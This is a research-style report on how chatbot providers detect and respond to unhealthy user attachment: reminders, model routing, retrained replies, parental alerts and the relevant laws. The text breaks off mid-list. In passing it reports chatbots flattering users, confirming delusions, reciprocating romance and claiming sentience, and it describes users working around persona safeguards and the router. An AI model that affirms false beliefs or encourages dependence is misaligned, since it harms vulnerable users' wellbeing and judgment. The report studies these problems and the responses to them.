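# What chatbot providers do about unhealthy user-chatbot relationships, and whether it works

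## From a flagged conversation to a response

Most people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for work, study or information. Some also talk to them for company or comfort, and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika exist mainly for that. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

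A small share of these people develop an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot, and providers use automated systems to find them. These systems flag messages, conversations or accounts that may show a risk. They usually rely on a classifier, a model that assigns text to categories such as "signs of emotional reliance" or "none". After a flag, the provider may do anything from changing the chatbot's next reply to reporting the user to the police.

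Waiting for users to complain would not work well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users who had taken on false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them still rated the conversations well.

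### Attachment, devotion and shared delusion

Sharma and colleagues grade exclusive attachment by severity. In mild cases, the user enjoys a routine with the chatbot but keeps an independent sense of worth. In moderate cases, the chatbot starts to replace people ("you understand me better than anyone"). In severe cases, the user's identity depends on it ("I don't know who I am without you"). In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people describing their own addictive use. One person had logged in every day to talk to a bot as if it were a partner, neglecting more important things.

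Affection or frequent use alone does not make a relationship unhealthy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from emotional reliance, which it describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. By that definition, someone who chats every night but still sees friends and gets to work is engaging healthily. "Dependence" is another word for this kind of emotional reliance. Nguyen and colleagues instead call any use of an AI for emotional support "reliance", and reserve "overreliance" for such use when it is compulsive, exclusive or reduces autonomy.

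Devotion is loyalty to a particular chatbot or persona, strong enough that the user acts on its behalf or defends it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes it most clearly, using 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Participants worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its persona despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Another believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote of killing people who worked there. A devoted user may therefore treat a safeguard as an attack on the companion.

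A shared delusion grows over many messages, with both sides adding to it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, describes reading more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the world's fate lay in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those transcripts. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in some Claude conversations. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user took the reply as proof and moved on to a larger claim.

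The three forms often occur together. Every participant in Moore and colleagues' study expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot and took it to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These associations come from the logs of people chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show how such relationships develop but not how common they are. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on transcripts from 18 users, found that newer chatbots still show behaviours typical of these spirals.

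The pattern builds up over time, so a single message is poor evidence of it. Nguyen and colleagues coded 114 donated conversations from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure roleplay, and found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of them. The most common codes were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, so a system that flagged any one sign would flag most users of a companion app. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the coded turns, which suggests that looking for an accumulation of signs would narrow the flags to a few people. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time, and OpenAI has acknowledged that a warning sign can look benign when the model lacks the context of an earlier chat.

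### How many users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups.

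The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warned that it could change materially as definitions and methods improved, and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result for something so rare. It also counts people based on whether their messages fit a description, without an examination by a clinician.

Anthropic's figures count conversations, not users. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations and severe dependency in 1 in 2,500. The closest category to devotion is severe "authority projection", in which users submitted to Claude's judgment or addressed it as "Master". It appeared in 1 in 3,900 conversations. These rates can't be converted into shares of users without knowing how many conversations an affected user has and how many of those show the problem.

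### Why most flags may be wrong

A detector's recall is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false flags to get useful recall. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if only one person in 10,000 is ill. The footnote doesn't include figures for recall or precision, so the following illustration uses an invented detector.

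Suppose 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk (0.15%, to match OpenAI's estimate), and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 1,350 / 1,500, or 90%. Precision is 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of healthy users, but there are so many healthy users that they make up most of those flagged. For even half of the flags to be right at the same recall, that 1% would have to fall to about 0.14%.

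The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with published accuracy figures. If one in five users in the test set is at risk, this imaginary detector's precision rises to about 96%, with no change to the detector. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors at that ratio, and they warn that the resulting precision does not hold at natural rates.

A provider can improve precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message from 0 to 10 and set a cutoff of nine for codes about harm. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with 69 of 81 suicide labels (85%) and 82 of 133 violence labels (62%), both far better than 12%. But checking only the marked messages can't show how many such messages the model missed because they scored below the cutoff.

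All this pushes providers towards mild responses. In the illustration, any automatic response to a flag also reaches 9,985 people who did not need it. They lose a few seconds if it is a suggestion to take a break, but a ban or a message to a relative gives nearly nine in ten of the people affected a serious grievance. Human readers can weed out the false flags first, but if the illustration were scaled up to ChatGPT's size, they would have about nine million flagged users to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up.

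Stopping at a milder response also carries risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police allege that the account's owner killed eight people the following February. The account was flagged for violence, but providers face the same choice between acting on a doubtful signal and holding back when a conversation is flagged for dependence.

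False flags also cannot explain why a company withholds from adults a rule that could apply to everyone, because such a rule needs no detector. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the company could give adults the same protection but doesn't because the harmful features are profitable, though this motive is Elgan's inference.

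### The responses, mildest first

The responses below are ordered by how much control each takes away from the user. The order is rough because a user might well mind losing a favourite model more than having a stranger read a chat.

| Response | What happens | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A message suggests stopping for a while | Time: a long session |
| AI reminder | A notice that the user is talking to a machine and not a person | Time, or the start of a chat |
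| Retrained reply | The model encourages human contact or offers a helpline | The conversation itself, with no separate flag |
| Safety routing | A different model answers a sensitive message | A flag |
| Teen restrictions | The provider limits content and claims of feeling | Age alone |
| Human review | Trained staff read the conversation and decide whether to act | A flag |
| Alert to a parent or Trusted Contact | Someone close to the user receives a short notice | A flag, then human review |
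| Account ban | The provider closes the account | A flag, then human review |
| Police referral | The provider reports the user to law enforcement | A flag, then human review |

Age rules can be much stricter than they appear in the table. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended roleplay for everyone under 18, whether or not they showed any sign of trouble. Providers also sometimes retire a model, withdrawing it from all users at once rather than in response to an individual flag.

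The response depends on the kind of flag. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced safety routing for sensitive and emotional topics in general, so a message about loneliness or love for the chatbot could plausibly trigger it. Responses outside the chat have narrower triggers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) limits alerts to serious concerns about self-harm, and only for adults who have named a contact in advance. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI may tell parents about a teenager's acute distress, bans users who violate its usage policies, and notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. Dependence on a chatbot is not among these triggers, so an adult who has given up friends and sleep for one, but who mentions neither suicide nor violence, will usually get only the responses inside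 the chat.

### Five meanings of "it worked"

Interruption means a lasting fall in a user's dependence on a chatbot or devotion to it. A response can do some good without causing that fall, and people who say a safeguard works may mean any of five outcomes.

1. A better reply. The chatbot stops claiming to love the user, or stops confirming a delusion. This is the easiest outcome to measure because the evidence is the chatbot's own text. The emotional reliance test in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document for that model, checks whether the model produces disallowed content. The user's condition does not enter into it.

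2. A shorter session. The user stops sooner on a given day. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected show how little this can mean: the median conversation ran to 14 messages, but the 19 users had 4,761 conversations between them. Someone who closes one chat can open another.

3. Less use over weeks. This is harder to achieve, because people come back. Among the 197 Reddit entries in which Shen and colleagues found symptoms of addiction, 45 described relapse, meaning a failed attempt to cut down. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again. A study that stopped counting on the day of the deletion would have recorded a success.

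4. Weaker attachment. The user needs the chatbot less, or no longer defends it and acts for it. If the change lasts, this is interruption. Measuring it usually takes a questionnaire, and the questionnaires are in doubt. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 young adults, of whom 74 called themselves dependent on AI chatbots, yet that group did not score as dependent on existing scales. Part of the mismatch may be one of meaning, since the participants mostly had in mind constant use and handing over tasks, and several of the scales ask about absorption or emotional ties.

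5. A better life, or a harm avoided. The user sleeps, works and sees people again, or a suicide or an assault does not happen. Weaker attachment does not guarantee any of this. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in 10.5% of their conversations, against 63.2% with some overreliance behaviour, so a good deal of attachment comes without visible harm and reducing it might change little. The outcome is also the hardest for a provider to see. A user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another company's chatbot or come to grief, and the chat log ends in the same way each time.

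## Responses inside the chat: reminders, model switching and retrained replies

### Break reminders

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to stop, and the user can continue with one click.

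OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before a reminder appears, and it said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. It also did not tie them to the subject of the conversation, so someone who has spent the afternoon debugging code should get the same message as someone who has spent it confiding in ChatGPT. Character.AI was more specific in October 2024, when it announced a notice after an hour-long session.

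In its August announcement, OpenAI presented the reminders as a way for users to stay in control of their time. It addressed emotional dependency separately, admitting that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise it and promising better detection. So OpenAI did not claim at launch that break reminders would reduce dependency, but by October it was listing them among its measures for people in distress.

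In July 2026, OpenAI announced more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend extended periods in ChatGPT, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI adds teen safety & learning tools to ChatGPT*. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) described a teenagers' version that combines break reminders with cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as an AI. OpenAI automatically moves users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Long use still triggers the reminders, and the August description gives no interval.

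### What the law requires

New York, California and China all require reminders. They differ on who must get them, how often, and whether the reminders are about time spent chatting or about the chatbot being an AI.

| Rule | Who gets the reminder | What it tells them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | Every user of an AI companion | They are not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours |
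| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours |
| California, SB 1119 (from 1 July 2027) | Users under 18 | How they are using the chatbot; it is an AI | The AI notice recurs "periodically" in long interactions; the law fixes no interval |
| China, Article 18 | Every user of a human-like companion service | Watch the time | Every two hours of continuous use |
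| China, Article 18 | Users who show signs of excessive dependence | The content comes from an AI | When the provider notices the signs |

New York's rule, *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), is the shortest, with a single sentence about telling users they are not talking to a human. It covers adults as well as children and does not mention breaks.

California is changing its reminder rule. The 2025 law, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires one notice for known minors that combines a break reminder with a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which deletes that requirement. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that the new law had broad support, including from OpenAI.

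The replacement goes beyond reminders by limiting how long children can use companion chatbots. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all the companion chatbots a company controls. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. A company that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so some adults could face the one-hour limit too.

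California may have no break-reminder requirement for the first half of 2027. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, unless they set their own date. If the deletion of the three-hour reminder follows that rule, the requirement would end at the start of 2027, six months before the new duties begin. In between, companies would still have to identify a chatbot as artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human.

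China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude services such as customer service, work assistants and study tools. In the full text, which I read as the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the two-hour reminder applies to any continuous use, and only the pop-up about AI-generated content depends on signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) could mislead English readers because it lists the reminder among the duties that arise when a user shows signs of dependence.

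That pop-up is the only reminder in the table that a provider must send because a user seems dependent, so it is the only one that requires some way to flag such users. Article 18 does not define the signs of dependence or set a standard of accuracy. The penalties are small for a large company. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers.

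### Long sessions or frequent visits

Most of these intervals are based on continuous use, which may be the wrong measure. Milton and colleagues asked their 290 young adults how often they used chatbots, how long each session lasted, how long ago they had started and how their use had changed. Session length did not clearly differ between participants who felt dependent and those who did not. Among the measures that did differ clearly, frequency had the strongest correlation with self-reported dependence (0.53, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The typical participant who felt dependent used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the typical participant who did not. Those who felt dependent were also more likely to say their use had increased a lot.

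Someone who opens a companion app fifteen times a day for ten minutes each time uses it for two and a half hours, but no single visit comes near a two-hour or three-hour threshold. In New York this person would see the daily notice that the companion is not human. Under China's rule they would see no reminder about time unless the provider decided to add up separate visits. Someone who uses the same app for one long afternoon, and doesn't open it again for a week, would get all the reminders.

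Participants reported their own habits at a single point in time, so the finding doesn't show whether frequent use leads to dependence or follows from it. The researchers also counted a difference only if it was both large and statistically significant, so a modest link with session length could have gone unreported. Only five of the 74 people who called themselves dependent used chatbots for companionship-related reasons, such as talking to favourite characters. For someone attached to a companion chatbot, a four-hour session every night could well be a better warning sign than the number of visits. Milton and colleagues cite earlier research in which time spent with a chatbot predicted greater loneliness and emotional dependence.

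Measuring total time over a day would detect both habits, and California's two-hour daily limit does this, but only for minors. SB 1119 also requires companies to turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default for children. Each change removes a reason for children to return to the chatbot, which a break reminder doesn't do.

In the post that launched break reminders, OpenAI wrote that it does not judge success by time spent but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible reading for most users. But for a few, according to Milton and colleagues' evidence, frequent return goes with feeling dependent, and a pop-up about session length does not address that habit.

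### Could AI reminders backfire?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, raised a different objection in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argued that telling people a chatbot is not human may not reduce attachment and may make some users worse off.

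The laws assume that people become attached partly because they forget they are talking to a chatbot, so a reminder should weaken the attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports two researchers' objection that people in relationships with chatbots already know this. Several studies have found that people form strong attachments despite knowing it. These findings are good evidence that attached users aren't simply confused, but weaker evidence about whether reminders work, because being reminded of a fact in the middle of an intimate conversation is different from knowing it in general.

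They then argue that reminders could strengthen attachment, in three steps:

1. People confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. They expect that it won't judge them, tease them or turn a school or workplace against them.
2. Confiding makes people feel closer. Campos-Castillo, in an interview with Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment.
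3. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may therefore lead users to confide more and become more attached.

The researchers cite evidence for steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is an inference, and it fits awkwardly with their opening point that users already know they are talking to a machine. If users learn nothing new from a notice, it is unclear why they would start to confide more. A notice could plausibly bring the fact to mind just as someone is deciding how much to reveal, but testing this would require an experiment that shows reminders to only some users and compares what the two groups disclose.

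The argument about distress is more direct. Some people get comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't a person, a mixture that researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius argues that a lonely person who is told their one source of support isn't human may feel even more alone. Research has documented the mixed feelings, but whether a reminder makes the sadness worse, and for how long, again has to be inferred.

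Their gravest concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo suggests that a user who is told the companion can't be reached in this reality might try to leave it to join the companion. She points to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide, and to press coverage of two teenagers who died after regular conversations with chatbots. Both teenagers had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move into alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether interest in that community led to risky chatbot use, or whether other troubles led to both the interest and the chatbot use. These cases show that the wish exists, but not that a reminder has ever caused or intensified it.

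New York's required wording is milder than Campos-Castillo's account of it. She told Higley that the state requires companies to say that a companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Section 1702, as published in November 2025, requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Her version could plausibly hurt an attached user more, because it means the affection isn't returned.

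Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts and less risky in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to send them. A fixed timer conflicts with that advice because it will sometimes go off at the worst moment. China's pop-up for people who show signs of dependence conflicts with it even more, since those users are the most likely to have organized their day around the companion.

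Most of this criticism does not apply to time reminders, because they suggest a break without telling users that their companion is unreal. Their weakness may be that people ignore them, a problem researchers have studied for longer in gambling and gaming.

### Safety routing

Safety routing changes which model answers. In 2025 ChatGPT users could choose among several models, and some had strong preferences, especially for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also introduced a router, which uses the context of a conversation to select either a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

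On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon use the router for safety. For example, when its system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would answer, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them. This resistance is relevant because some devoted users work hard to get a familiar persona back.

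By the end of the month the system was running as a test, and users had noticed. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called strong reactions and described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Many people read this as an expansion, since acute distress is a much narrower category. But OpenAI's first announcement had already used the broader phrase "some sensitive conversations" and given acute distress as an example.

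From Turley's statement and the earlier post, the process works like this:

1. The user picks a model and sends a message.
2. The system checks whether the conversation touches on a sensitive or emotional topic.
3. If it does, a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics writes the reply.
4. The switch is temporary. The system decides again at the next message, and the user's chosen model may return.
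5. ChatGPT identifies the active model if the user asks.

Someone using ChatGPT as a tool may not notice a switch like this. But a user attached to a particular persona can find that its tone changes just after they have said something personal, then changes back a message or two later. They may think the companion has turned cold, or that the company is interfering with it.

The Decoder reported that a user known as Lex tested the system and found it often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered the switch, and other users confirmed similar results. The Decoder also reported critics' complaints that OpenAI did not show when or why it had switched models, and that the practice felt patronising and did not clearly separate protecting children from restricting everyone.

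These tests are decent evidence that ordinary emotional messages could trigger a switch. They can't show how often it happened across ChatGPT, because people who suspect a router will write messages to set it off. The persona finding is more relevant to dependence. Attached users are likely to ask whether the chatbot is conscious or still "itself", but so are philosophy students. A router that reacts to such questions will reach many devoted users and also annoy a lot of curious ones.

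Turley answered that the switch resembles the way ChatGPT already sends difficult questions to reasoning models, and that the aim is always to give answers in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This explains why a company would want a router, but not why users had to ask to find out that one had been used. A small label on each redirected reply would have met that complaint without weakening the safeguard, although determined users could also have learned from it which phrases to avoid.

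It is unclear whether the router still works this way in late 2026. OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that it had re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models, which suggests that the September test had become a regular feature. Its August 2026 description of ChatGPT for Teens covers break reminders, AI cues and the model's behaviour but does not mention switching models, though OpenAI may still do it. Routing is less necessary now that the company has retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, and retrained its default model to handle the same conversations.

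### Retrained replies

Retraining affects every conversation with the model, so it does not depend on a separate system detecting the right message. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, describing the signs of a problem and examples of good and bad replies. It asked outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies and rated the model's answers. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides and measured how often it failed to do so.

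At the same time, the company revised the Model Spec to state more explicitly that the model should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. The model should also respond with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

OpenAI published a sample reply to an attached user who says they would rather talk to AIs like ChatGPT than to real people. The model says it is glad they enjoy the conversations and adds, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It also says that people can surprise and challenge the user in ways a chatbot can't, and ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier.

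The chatbot sets a limit without rejecting the user, which makes sense for someone who might take a colder answer as one more rejection. But it also promises to be there at any time, and its closing question invites another message. A user who answers honestly may tell the chatbot why people are hard to talk to, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect that sort of disclosure to deepen attachment. The answer could equally start a useful conversation about meeting people. The sample ends with the chatbot's question, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

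The sample reply to a deluded user is firmer. A frightened person writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, then states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It suggests a calming exercise, such as naming five things the person can see, encourages them to contact a mental health professional, a doctor or someone they trust, and gives the number of a US crisis line. In Allan Brooks's conversations, by contrast, ChatGPT built up the false belief.

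This reply, too, encourages the person to keep talking and asks which part frightens them most. That is easy to defend in an emergency, since someone panicking at night may have nobody else to talk to before morning. It is harder to defend if the same person returns every night for months and each conversation ends with an invitation to continue. OpenAI's published scores would not show when a reply that is right for the moment also adds to a habit.

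The rules are stricter for teenagers. Under OpenAI's specification for users under 18, the model should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children in California, claiming a special understanding of them, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The requirement also covers chatbots' claims to be sentient or capable of emotion.

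China has extended part of this to adults. Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and Article 10 forbids making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. These rules govern the product's design, whereas a reminder leaves the design unchanged and relies on the user to resist it. They will be harder to enforce than a reminder requirement, because inspectors can time a pop-up but must judge what counts as pandering.

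### Ending the conversation

A companion can also make it harder to leave by pleading with the user or starting a new topic when they say goodbye. Under Article 19 of the Chinese rules, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and must not prolong the conversation to keep them. SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return often. Both rules protect a decision the user has already made, which could help the people in Shen and colleagues' study who kept relapsing when they tried to quit.

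In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps, for rare cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried to redirect the conversation. It introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case the model has interests that deserve protection, rather than to address unhealthy relationships. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, since this could cut that person off from help.

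An affectionate user who talks to Claude every night would not normally meet those conditions. Even if Claude did end the chat, the user could immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there.

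## Responses that reach beyond the chat: parents, contacts, reviewers, bans and police

Reminders, rerouted messages and retrained replies involve only the user and the chatbot, but OpenAI's stronger measures bring in other people. The table shows how these measures work in ChatGPT. It includes the teenagers' version because a user's age affects who may be told about a problem.

| Measure | What sets it off | Who decides | What other people learn | How the user can refuse or object |
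|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' version | A stated age of 13 to 17, or an estimate that the user is under 18 | Software | Nothing | An adult can prove their age |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress, such as thoughts of self-harm | Trained reviewers | That there is a concern, without a transcript | The teenager can refuse or remove the link to the parent's account |
| Alert to a Trusted Contact | A serious concern about self-harm | Trained reviewers | That self-harm came up, without a transcript | The user can name nobody, or remove the contact later |
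| Account ban | A violation of the usage policies | Trained reviewers | A linked parent hears of a ban for violence | Appeal to OpenAI |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI staff, after a closer investigation | Police can receive the user's messages | OpenAI describes no opt-out |

### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. The parent can then set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off voice mode, memory or image generation. Linking also reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and only the parent can lift those limits. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will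 get a notice.

Alerts begin with software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted at launch that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent.

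OpenAI said at launch that it would not share a teenager's conversations with parents (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*, 2025). The alert should tell parents just enough to start a conversation of their own. But in August 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT safety features for teens* (Mullick, 2026) reported an exception for "limited situations involving serious safety concerns". OpenAI's April 2026 safety policy mentioned no such exception and promised to share only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. Mullick may have been describing the alerts loosely, but a teenager deciding what to confide would want to know which version is right.

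The alerts reach only parents with linked accounts. A teenager who is hiding a relationship with a chatbot has reason to decline an invitation to link accounts, and a parent who doesn't know about the relationship has less reason to send one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described families' engagement with the controls as "encouraging".

Age prediction covers some of the teenagers this misses. It uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether someone is under 18. OpenAI promised the system when it launched parental controls, and was rolling it out by January 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the system now keeps checking for new signals and can move a user into the teenagers' version later. Adults moved by mistake can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

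OpenAI originally planned to apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. That protects more children but requires more adults to identify themselves. A wrong guess could be harder on an adult who is romantically attached to ChatGPT than on other adults, because it would take away the romantic language without warning.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, combines automatic placement with the stricter rules on romance, dependence and claims of feeling described earlier, and the model must not imply that it is conscious. Teenagers can still choose accent colours and voices, which OpenAI says will make the product feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. OpenAI also announced new parental notifications about eating disorders.

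Automatic placement doesn't link a teenager's account to a parent's, and the parental controls work only once accounts are linked, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A 15-year-old without a linked parent therefore gets the stricter model, but no parent can set quiet hours or receive alerts. The child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

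Quiet hours are probably the most useful parental control for a dependent teenager, since they can stop late-night use. But the parent has to suspect a problem first. OpenAI says it alerts parents about self-harm, acute distress, eating disorders and violence, so four hours of affectionate conversation a night would not trigger an alert.

### What parents want to know

Many parents want to hear about much more than crises. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, after five pilot interviews. The participants read excerpts from Character.AI conversations that users aged 13 to 21 had donated, and explained what worried them and what they thought should happen next.

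Parents tended to react to single events, and one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange could be enough for them to call a conversation high-risk. Many wanted alerts about crises and also about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. One wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation", and another suggested weekly summaries.

The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or sustained dependence. Most wanted to involve parents only in serious cases. One would offer a hotline after a passing mention of self-harm and tell the parents if such mentions became a pattern. Another said any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling.

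Their main worry was that surveillance would stop teenagers from talking openly. One expert said no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents. Experts also said some parents would overreact or not know how to help. But the two groups agreed that an alert should contain an explanation of the concern and advice on discussing it, rather than a raw transcript.

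OpenAI's system is much closer to what the experts wanted, because it has a high threshold, a human check and limited disclosure. It differs from their approach on dependence, which they judged by how often and how long someone used a companion, and whether this crowded out school, family and hobbies. Outside a crisis, they generally preferred to offer the teenager resources or nudge them towards a trusted adult. A system built on their advice would therefore detect dependence in a teenager who never mentioned self-harm, but probably wouldn't alert the parents.

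The study is based on adults' predictions, not on interviews with teenagers or tests of alerts. Its definition of "expert" was also fairly broad, since a relevant degree was enough to qualify. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. That fits the experts' warning, though children who are angry about an app are more likely to review it.

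Less openness might have some benefit. If confiding in a chatbot deepens attachment, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue, a teenager who holds back because a parent might find out could become less attached. But that teenager would also give the software fewer signs of a crisis, and might have nobody else to tell.

### Trusted Contact

Adults got a similar alert system on 7 May 2026, but it works only if they choose to use it. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

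1. The user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in the ChatGPT settings. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.
2. The contact receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
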